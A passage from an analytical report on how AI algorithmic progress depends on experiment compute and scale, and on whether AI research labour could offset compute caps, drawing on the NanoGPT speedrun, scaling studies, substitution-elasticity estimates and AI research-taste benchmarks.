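Unlike Barnett's papers, the speedrun provides some information about failures. In a second study, on the cost of progress in the contest for people and AI systems, METR (2026) interviewed two contributors who had set about 25 records between them. They had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. One tried about 30 ideas over three days at Christmas, and only one worked, cutting training time by 3.1 per cent. Yet each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all of their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They said it was common to experiment on a single chip and rent the full machine only for the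 final tests.

If an H100 costs about $3 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed, $3,000 to $4,000 buys between 1.4 and 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. The conversion is rough because one of the two contributors also used free computing from Google and the other used discounted chips. But it suggests that each contributor's whole effort, including failures, used about as much compute as training GPT-2 once. Spread over many months, that would have fit easily within a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month.

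The work does not require a career in AI either. *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* was written by a record holder who had a job in another field and had studied language models for six months in his free time. He came up with most of that 20 per cent himself. He advises testing many plausible ideas quickly rather than spending long predicting which will work. A rule meant to stop this kind of research would have to reach hobbyists with rented chips, who are much harder to find than the staff of a few large companies.

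METR estimates that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, and that this stayed roughly constant as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The estimate rests on two interviews and AI-generated guesses about the effort behind each record, and METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. Still, contributors kept finding improvements on the same eight chips while the experiments in Barnett's catalogue grew larger each year. This supports the view that researchers used big clusters partly because they were available.

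Most of the speed-up, however, came from ideas that somebody else had already found. METR sorted the records by origin and attributed a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to techniques they adapted and 1.6 to techniques they invented. The contest does not count the compute used to discover the borrowed ideas. An original idea also took about eight times as much work as a borrowed one for the same gain. Invention still became more common, rising from one of the first 20 records to 33 per cent of those after January 2025, so progress did not stop when the published ideas ran out.

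### Whether the methods work in large models

The one invention among the first 20 records was Muon, an optimiser introduced in October 2024. Unlike AdamW, it treats a whole matrix of weights at once. Any matrix of proposed changes G can be written as U S V^T, where S holds the strength of the change in each direction. Muon replaces G with approximately U V^T, which makes the strengths about equal, so a few strong directions cannot dominate the update. Calculating this exactly would be too slow, but five rounds of matrix multiplication give a good approximation and add less than 2 per cent to training time. Its inventors worked out many of the details in an even smaller contest, on recognising tiny images.

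Muon clearly carried over to large models, and some of the largest open ones now use it. METR notes its use in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two Chinese models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it for most parts of the network, with AdamW kept for a few. The size of the gain depends on the set-up. In the speedrun, Muon needed about 1.5 times less data than AdamW. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that it needed 10 to 15 per cent less training data, which is a compute-equivalent gain of less than 1.2. *MONA* (2026) cites a gain of about 2 from a test on a model with 16 billion parameters, a run far larger than anything in the contest.

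Muon is the contest's great success, so it is weak evidence about the average record. Other evidence comes from applying many of the methods together to bigger models. The organiser scaled up the October 2024 speedrun code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That gain of about 2.5 times is smaller than the gain on the small model, where the same code was about 3.5 times faster than the baseline. Karpathy later used many of the contest's ideas in nanochat, as he explains in a post quoted by Willison (2026).

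In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach compares the main speedrun with a second one for a 350-million-parameter model and finds similar gains in both, slightly larger in the smaller model. Nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations. None of the methods clearly became more valuable with scale, as one would expect if contestants test everything on one small model. The speedrun is therefore good evidence about scale-invariant improvements but weak evidence about the scale-dependent ones that concern Josephson.

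Some of the tricks probably work only at the model size contestants tuned them for. The organiser doubts that methods which impose extra structure on the network will improve much larger models. His example is logit softcapping, which keeps a model's output scores within a fixed range, although the speedrun borrowed it from Google's Gemma 2, a model many times larger. Researchers would need bigger training runs to find out whether he is right, because the contest's model has only 124 million parameters.

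## The compute needed to confirm that an improvement works at scale

A method that helps a model with 124 million parameters may help a model a thousand times larger more, less or not at all. Developers therefore test a new method at several sizes before using it in an expensive training run, and the larger tests can take far more compute than the discovery did. On eight H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10^21 FLOP takes 3.7 days and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes ten years. If developers need tests that large, a cap on compute slows algorithmic progress even when new ideas take little compute to find.

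### Why a gain changes with size

A small experiment measures the compute-equivalent gain at only one model size, and anyone who applies that value to a large model assumes that the gain doesn't change with scale.

The rules for dividing a training budget between parameters and data show how badly this assumption can fail. Gundlach and colleagues start from the loss formula in the Chinchilla work:

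L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the amount of data in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the older rule from Kaplan and colleagues gives about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens. The formula gives the lowest loss with about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. The table shows, for each run size, how much compute the better division saves and how long one run takes.

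| Size of run (FLOP) | Time on 8 H100s | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^19 | 53 minutes | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 9 hours | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 3.7 days | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 5 weeks | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 1 year | 7 |
| 10^24 | 10 years | 18 |

The two rules agree at 10^19 FLOP, so a direct comparison at that scale would show no difference between them. Later researchers traced the mistake in Kaplan's rule partly to the small size of the original experiments.

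The ranking of datasets can also change with scale. *pretraining progress is mostly data* found that small models learned less from the Pile, a varied collection of text, than from the older OpenWebText. It still predicts that the Pile will do better at larger scale, because OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens and a large run would exhaust it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, reports that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

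Some post-training methods may work only on models above a certain size. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model that never succeeds at its training tasks gets no reward to learn from. Forethought thinks it likely that these methods work much better at larger scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

Gains also overlap, so a method may add less to a model that already uses others. Gundlach and colleagues measured four refinements made since 2017. Multiplying their separate gains gives a factor of 3.55, but the four together improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.33.

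### Testing at a ladder of sizes

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, described their company's procedure in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Researchers first try ideas on a small model, in experiments that might take an hour or two. They repeat the promising ones at medium size and then in larger experiments. They also have to test the successful ideas together, because two methods that each help alone may interfere with each other.

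Dean recommends setting up a test problem at a thousandth of full scale and trying 100,000 ideas on it. If "scale" means compute, trying them all takes the same compute as a hundred full-sized training runs. Shazeer complained that everyone wants to run their own experiment at maximum scale, which he called "a human problem".

Most ideas fail at some stage. Shazeer gave a brilliant researcher's surest idea a 2 per cent chance of working, and he told Patel that improvements fail to combine "50% of the time". Dean said most ideas never reach that stage because their first results are disappointing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, describing many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". These are offhand comments, so they support the view that failure is common but not any particular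 failure rate.

Test runs at the upper end of the scaling ladder can be very large. In a discussion quoted in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI staff mention "a number of very large de-risking runs" for that model. They also explain that it is hard to tell whether a change has helped, because if the test text resembles the training text, a change that only improves memorisation will look like a gain in intelligence. The best test they found was OpenAI's internal code, which they knew was not public.

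But the ladder stops short of the final model, which is usually larger than anything the developer has tested. Shazeer calls runs at this size "N = 1 experiments", in which a team watches the single run and tries to work out why it is going well or badly. Every frontier developer therefore relies partly on extrapolation, and the practical question is how far below the final size it can stop testing.

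### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

If most improvements worked equally well at every size, small experiments should be able to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain implied by the rate Ho and colleagues fitted. Gundlach and colleagues tried this with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

The individual gains were small. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, gave a 1.17-fold gain. Rotary encoding, a newer way of marking each token's position in the text, gave 1.44. Moving the step that keeps signals at a steady size gave 1.87, and replacing an older optimiser, SGD, with AdamW gave 1.67. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 per cent difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, gave a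 7.9-fold gain.

Some improvements are hard to test in such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates of their efficiency gains from other work: about 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total gain to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that a few improvements become more valuable as runs get larger. They compared LSTMs with older and current Transformers, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The fitted exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older Transformer and 0.093 for the current one.

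The exponents determine how fast the Transformer's advantage grows. If a Transformer uses compute T and an LSTM needs compute S to match it, their losses above the floor are equal, so S^(−0.067) is proportional to T^(−0.093). S is then proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or T^1.39, and the advantage S/T is proportional to T^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

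Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction gives a further 3.7-fold gain. The scale-invariant improvements contribute another factor of 2.6, including a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts. The product is about 3,360, within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain.

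Two scale-dependent changes, with gains of 352-fold and 3.7-fold, account for 72 and 16 per cent of the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain, or 88 per cent together. These shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. For someone limited to runs of 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together might give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over a decade.

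The yearly rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If developers trained mixture-of-experts Transformers with ever more compute but invented nothing new, their efficiency would appear to rise by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the gain from mixture-of-experts would stay twofold.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

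The main objection, which Anson Ho raises in his article for Epoch AI, is that the experiments were tiny. The version he reviewed used Transformer runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, and LSTM runs of less than 10^17, to estimate gains at 10^23. The latest version extrapolates only to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, still more than 10,000 times larger than 10^18. A slope measured on tiny models may not hold at that scale.

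Small errors in the slope also make a large difference over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent in either direction. Even with the curve fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it in every case.

The LSTM may have been at a disadvantage as well. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might have narrowed the gap, as they did for SGD, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam for training Transformers. However, an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs. Other studies, comparing different designs, found little change in the exponent.

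The case for scale dependence would be stronger if Gundlach and colleagues had not treated the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2x. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One estimates 7x for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates 20x for a run of only 10^20 FLOP.

Recent progress is harder to explain this way. Ho points out that models improved in the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the likelier cause. The reconstruction is strong evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It is much weaker evidence that the next improvement will behave the same way, because it stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

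### Dependent and independent improvements

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* and tested it in models closer to practical size. They call scale-invariant improvements "compute-independent". "Compute-dependent" improvements have little effect at low compute, or even do harm, but help a lot at high compute.

They began by estimating gains from published results. In the original Transformer paper, the best earlier English-to-French system had used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and the smaller Transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10^18, a more than 20-fold gain. A similar comparison for the larger Transformer gave a gain of about 50 times. They estimated gains of 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts and 4.8 to 7 times for sparse attention, which links each token to only some of the earlier ones. They class all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent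 improvements were smaller. Rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which keeps the size of signals inside the network steady, each gave a gain of about 1.7 times.

The experiments used nanoGPT, Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each version trained for 50,000 steps. The gain from a method is the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss divided by the number the modified model needed, so a value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

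| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention and multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing data between parts of the attention mechanism, both hurt the smaller model but did almost no net harm to the larger one. A researcher with only the smaller model would have rejected both. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their framework and, like Josephson, conclude that hardware limits would slow progress without stopping it.

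Josephson, one of the paper's authors, cited a combined gain of 3.5 in his article, which comes from the smaller model. The gain fell to 1.8 in a model roughly twice the size, although a compute-independent improvement should give a steady gain as models grow. The models were also far from fully trained, since the full-size nanoGPT takes about 600,000 steps to converge.

The published results also seem inconsistent. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should give gains above 1 by the paper's definition, but the paper reports 0.93 and 0.96. The experiments still show that a method's value can change when a model only doubles in size, but they are too small to establish which methods keep their value at the frontier.

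### What laboratories spend on experiments

Leading developers treat experiments as important. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and about $500 million, or 10 per cent of that, on the final training runs for released models, including GPT-4.5. It based this on reports of OpenAI's total spending and separate estimates of the cost of training each released model.

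The other 90 per cent paid for synthetic data, basic research and other development work as well as tests of new methods. Still, the sum is enormous compared with anything in the NanoGPT speedrun. At $3 per H100-hour and 40 per cent of peak speed, $4.5 billion would buy about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for some 2,000 training runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, from 2026, extends the comparison from OpenAI to other companies and reaches the same conclusion about them. Compute budgets have also grown. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That total includes serving users, but if OpenAI spent only a tenth of it on experiments, that would equal its entire research and development compute spending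 in 2024.

Even with these budgets, developers run short of compute. OpenAI built GPT-5 by putting more effort into post-training instead of starting from a larger model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that post-training a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or compute for experiments.

This evidence doesn't prove that progress requires so much compute, since companies with plenty of chips have little reason to economise. Much of the spending also comes from going first. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

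### What a compute cap would slow

If the largest gains depend on scale, a compute cap slows algorithmic progress in two ways. It makes known methods less valuable. The Chinchilla rule, for example, gives an 18-fold efficiency gain at 10^24 FLOP but only a 1.8-fold gain at 10^21. A cap also keeps researchers from discovering some new methods, because they will drop an idea that looks useless at every permitted size. Gundlach and colleagues expect that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow progress for these reasons.

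The same reasoning counts against restricting research while compute keeps growing. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, so someone would soon notice. *AI 2040*, a policy proposal Forethought discusses, would slow algorithmic progress but let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. If improvements depend on scale, each increase in compute would make undiscovered methods easier to find.

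A cap does much less if small runs predict large ones well, and on this point the work by Gundlach and colleagues is evidence against their own conclusion. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an NVIDIA chip from 2017, and were enough to show that the Transformer scales more steeply than the LSTM. The size of the gain at 10^22 FLOP remained very uncertain, but a developer choosing between the two designs would not need to know it. Testing a method at several small sizes and comparing the slopes can reveal a scale-dependent improvement that a single test would miss.

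Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 study of compute-equivalent gains, makes a more general version of this argument. He notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer training runs are now at the frontier. Josephson replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, and that experiments of this size probably give enough signal without constant frontier runs. His reply supports the need for a lot of compute, but not the need for confirming runs at full size. A hundred H100s perform about 10^23 FLOP in a month. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would allow that experiment, while a limit of eight chips would make it take about a year.

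The form of the cap therefore matters more than the compute needed for a full-sized test. A developer who obeys a threshold of 10^24 FLOP only needs methods that work up to that limit, and can test them at any scale up to it. The threshold makes confirmation difficult only for methods meant for larger models. Someone planning a secret run above it would have to skip the largest preliminary tests and accept a higher risk of failure. A limit on the total number of chips would slow everyone, because it would reduce both the number of ideas researchers can test and the size of the tests.

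The level of the cap also affects how many improvements are left to find. Forethought suggests thinking of each level of compute as making a new set of improvements possible, which researchers then gradually use up. Frontier training runs have already used about 100 times 10^24 FLOP, so researchers have had time to find many of the methods that work at 10^24. A cap just below the frontier would leave them a newer set that they have explored less.

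Any of these caps would probably hinder work on data the least. Ho thinks the need for ever larger training runs may be less of a constraint on progress from better data. Researchers can compare two datasets by training small models on each. Filtering data may lose its value in very large models, but a cap would keep models at the sizes where it helps.

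## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce experiment compute

If a limit on chips leaves researchers with fewer and smaller experiments, they can recover part of the loss by choosing experiments more carefully. AI systems could soon do far more of that thinking than any company's staff. How much the limit slows algorithmic progress therefore depends on how well extra research labour can replace experiment compute. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of trade-off, but the data on its main parameter are poor. Direct tests of AI systems on research tasks are more informative, though they cover only part of the work.

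### Labour and compute in one formula

The formula treats research like a factory with two inputs. Tom Davidson applies it to AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour from people or AI systems. All three equal 1 at today's levels. α is the weight on compute, which Davidson sets to 0.5 so that both inputs count equally. ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other and determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per worker by σ per cent.

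When ρ is negative, the scarcer input caps the rate of progress. With ρ = −0.2 and compute held at 1, Y = [0.5 + 0.5 · L^(−0.2)]^(−5). As L grows toward infinity, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. Even an unlimited supply of researchers would therefore speed up progress by at most 32 times.

The table shows the pace of progress for several values of ρ when compute stays fixed and labour grows. The last column shows the labour needed to keep the pace at 1 after a tenfold cut in experiment compute.

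| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling | Labour that offsets a tenfold cut in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 | No amount |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 81 times |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 | 20 times |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None | 10 times |

If ρ is −0.2, a large increase in labour can offset a tenfold cut in experiment compute, but no amount of labour can offset a cut of more than 32-fold. If ρ is 0, enough labour can offset any cut. A small difference in ρ could therefore determine whether a strict cap slows automated research or only increases the labour needed to maintain its pace.

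According to Davidson, estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies that adding labour could speed up progress by a maximum of between about 2 and 100 times. Epoch AI has cited a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of 0.7. Davidson converts this to a ρ of about −0.4, at which even unlimited labour would speed up progress only sixfold.

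### Two opposite estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company-year, they estimated staff numbers, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the compute used in research. Then they measured how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to labour.

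Their first model uses research compute directly and gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. An elasticity above 1 means the inputs are substitutes, so more labour can keep raising output even if compute stays fixed. In the formula above, ρ would be about 0.6 and there would be no ceiling.

The second model replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

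E = x · K_res / K_train

K_res is research compute, K_train is the compute for training frontier models, and x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. This model gives an elasticity of substitution of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and near-frontier experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more of those experiments.

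The same history produces both results, depending on whether the input is taken to be compute or near-frontier experiments. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and labour's share of spending fell too, as happens when companies substitute compute for labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If such experiments are the true input, companies spent a growing share of their money on them even as they became more expensive, which suggests that companies could not do without them.

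Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had one report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, with a third as much going to research as to training, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes, in effect, that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though that number is the second model's central input. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies a very different ratio, with about nine times as much spending on other research and development as on final training runs.

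The choice between the two models also depends on the treaty. A fixed training compute threshold stops K_train from growing, so the same chips can run as many near-frontier experiments each year as before. A lower threshold lets them run more. A threshold would therefore relax the constraint that causes the pessimistic result. A limit on the total number of chips would reduce K_res as well.

### Why the bottleneck may be weaker

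Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, higher than nearly all the estimates from other industries, partly because he sees weaknesses in those estimates. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to measure short-run effects. A factory that doubles its staff overnight has too few machines, but over the years its managers adapt the work to the larger staff. Longer-run estimates are closer to zero, and Davidson expects AI researchers to reorganise their work in days or weeks.

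The estimates also count workers without accounting for their skill. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that is right, better researchers get much more out of the same chips. But the survey is weak evidence, because it had only eight respondents and they were guessing about a situation nobody has observed.

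Davidson also argues that compute matters only because it lets researchers run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so neither input stays fixed. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these get larger as the frontier advances. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, and that progress did not slow as near-frontier runs became scarcer.

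The historical part of this answer is weaker than it looks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s. This growth could have hidden the effect of scarcer experiments. Measured progress may also include gains that came from larger runs. The argument about small runs is better, but it holds only for methods whose value shows up at small scale.

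Davidson also finds the implied ceilings on the speed-up too low. He considers a maximum below tenfold implausible, because unlimited researchers could optimise every part of the software, design better experiments and stop bad ones early. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Finally, he argues that AI can progress by several routes, such as better data or better tools around a finished model, and that researchers will take whichever route compute restricts least.

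Even so, he puts the chance of a very fast takeoff, meaning at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware, at only 10 to 40 per cent. He also expects a compute bottleneck to matter little until AI labour exceeds the human contribution by several orders of magnitude. The table only partly supports this, since with 1,000 times the labour, progress at ρ = −0.2 is already only a third as fast as at ρ = 0.

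### Testing the choice of experiments

If AI systems choose experiments better than people do, they need less compute for the same result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this directly. Researchers call the judgement involved in picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results "taste", and the benchmark covers all of these except picking problems.

The evaluation consists of eight open-ended tasks, including selecting pre-training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words but never writes code. A second AI system (Claude Opus 4.8 in every run) carries out the experiment on a single H100, and the first model reads the report and plans the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 40 hours on an H100 comes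 to about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, so a group with 10^21 FLOP a month could run about 17 such projects.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many of them recently at companies such as OpenAI and NVIDIA. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading in the field. The experts had the same coding agent and budgets, but no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

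The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every three months (1.7 to 5.0).

On tasks like these, the best AI system could make up for an expert losing roughly half their chip time. The wide interval reflects large differences between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model. They measured time on one chip, so the result does not show that a developer could manage with half as many chips in parallel.

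A second measure from the same runs, the quality of the model's final result relative to the expert's regardless of speed, grew much more slowly. It doubled every 14.6 months and did not speed up after December 2025. Recent models have become much faster at reaching a result an expert could, but the best result they can get from a fixed budget has improved at the old rate. A developer under a permanent cap would care about both speed and final quality.

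The benchmark also suggests that AI labour can replace experiment compute within a single model. Jaffe and Sherburn forced Claude Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments, for up to 200,000 tokens at a time. The model began to predict results and to list conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. The total cost of a run rose by 53 per cent.

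Models can also save compute by predicting results well enough to skip the experiment. On 1,173 past experiments from the benchmark, the best models closed half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, later models will close 90 per cent of the gap by about October 2030.

### What the tests leave out

Every TasteVal task comes with the problem already chosen and a quick, accurate score, whereas in real research people usually have to invent their own measures of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The human baseline also came from the version with the scoring method, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with experts under the same conditions.

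Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' official submissions by originality, and none had a component that was not already in the published literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs had no new components either. The human experts also invented nothing in their official submissions, so the result may reflect the short budget as much as the models' ability. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The best experts measured random variation first and ignored smaller gains, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

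More copies of a model do not necessarily produce better ideas. *rTaste* (2026) asked AI agents to propose five inexpensive experiments based on a recent paper. On average, a model acting as a research team did not propose measurably better experiments than the same model working as a single researcher. *rTaste* also cites a risk assessment of four leading developers, which found no sign that agents were choosing research directions or deciding budgets at any of them.

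Experiments on a single H100 leave out scale, the most important omission for a treaty, because they can't show whether a method still helps in a run thousands of times larger. AI systems could plan the larger tests better and so need fewer of them, but someone would still have to run those tests.

### Agents on real training problems

Outside benchmarks, AI systems have already found improvements that developers use. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind agent that found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. That gain is tiny by the field's standards, but it applied to a system that skilled engineers had already optimised.

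The NanoGPT speedrun allows a closer comparison with people. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents from OpenAI and Anthropic worked for two weeks on a version of the contest in which entrants may change little besides the optimiser. Claude Opus 4.7 beat the human record of 2,990 training steps by 2 per cent, reaching 2,930. The agents used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, a successor to the H100, for about 10,000 runs.

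At $3 per chip-hour, the agents used more than ten times as much chip time as either of the speedrun contributors METR interviewed had paid for. The two contests differ, and Prime Intellect was using chips that would otherwise have been idle, so its agents had no reason to limit their use. But in this case AI labour multiplied the demand for experiments instead of replacing them.

In later tests on the main speedrun, agents started from the March 2026 record and had constant access to four eight-chip machines. Experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but after at most about $3,000 of spending, people could make further progress more cheaply.

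Newer models are probably better. METR (2026) included a constrained version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, among five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that September. METR (2026) found, based mainly on the same speedrun and information from Anthropic, that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

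The effect on a whole company is harder to measure. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

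The doubling is a rough figure. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The assessment describes a company with a great deal of compute, so a speed-up there does not show that AI labour would help as much under a cap.

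### Whether progress could sustain itself

If AI systems speed up AI research, they help produce better systems, which speed up the research further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, estimates how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. It measures capability on an Epoch AI index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

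The estimate multiplies three numbers. A 1 per cent rise in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1 per cent, because both have grown roughly threefold a year. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency then adds about 0.065 points of capability. The third number, e, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point of capability. Progress accelerates by itself if

1 × 6.5 × e > 1

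so e must exceed 0.154. A model one point better would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

Each point that AI models gain currently raises engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. This estimate is based on a report by engineers at Anthropic that Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points (ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, but also expects the effect per point to be rising.

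The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, while research effort still grows threefold, the first factor is ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough at the current 9 per cent. If the engineers were twice as productive instead of four times, the current figure would fall to about 4 per cent, below both thresholds.

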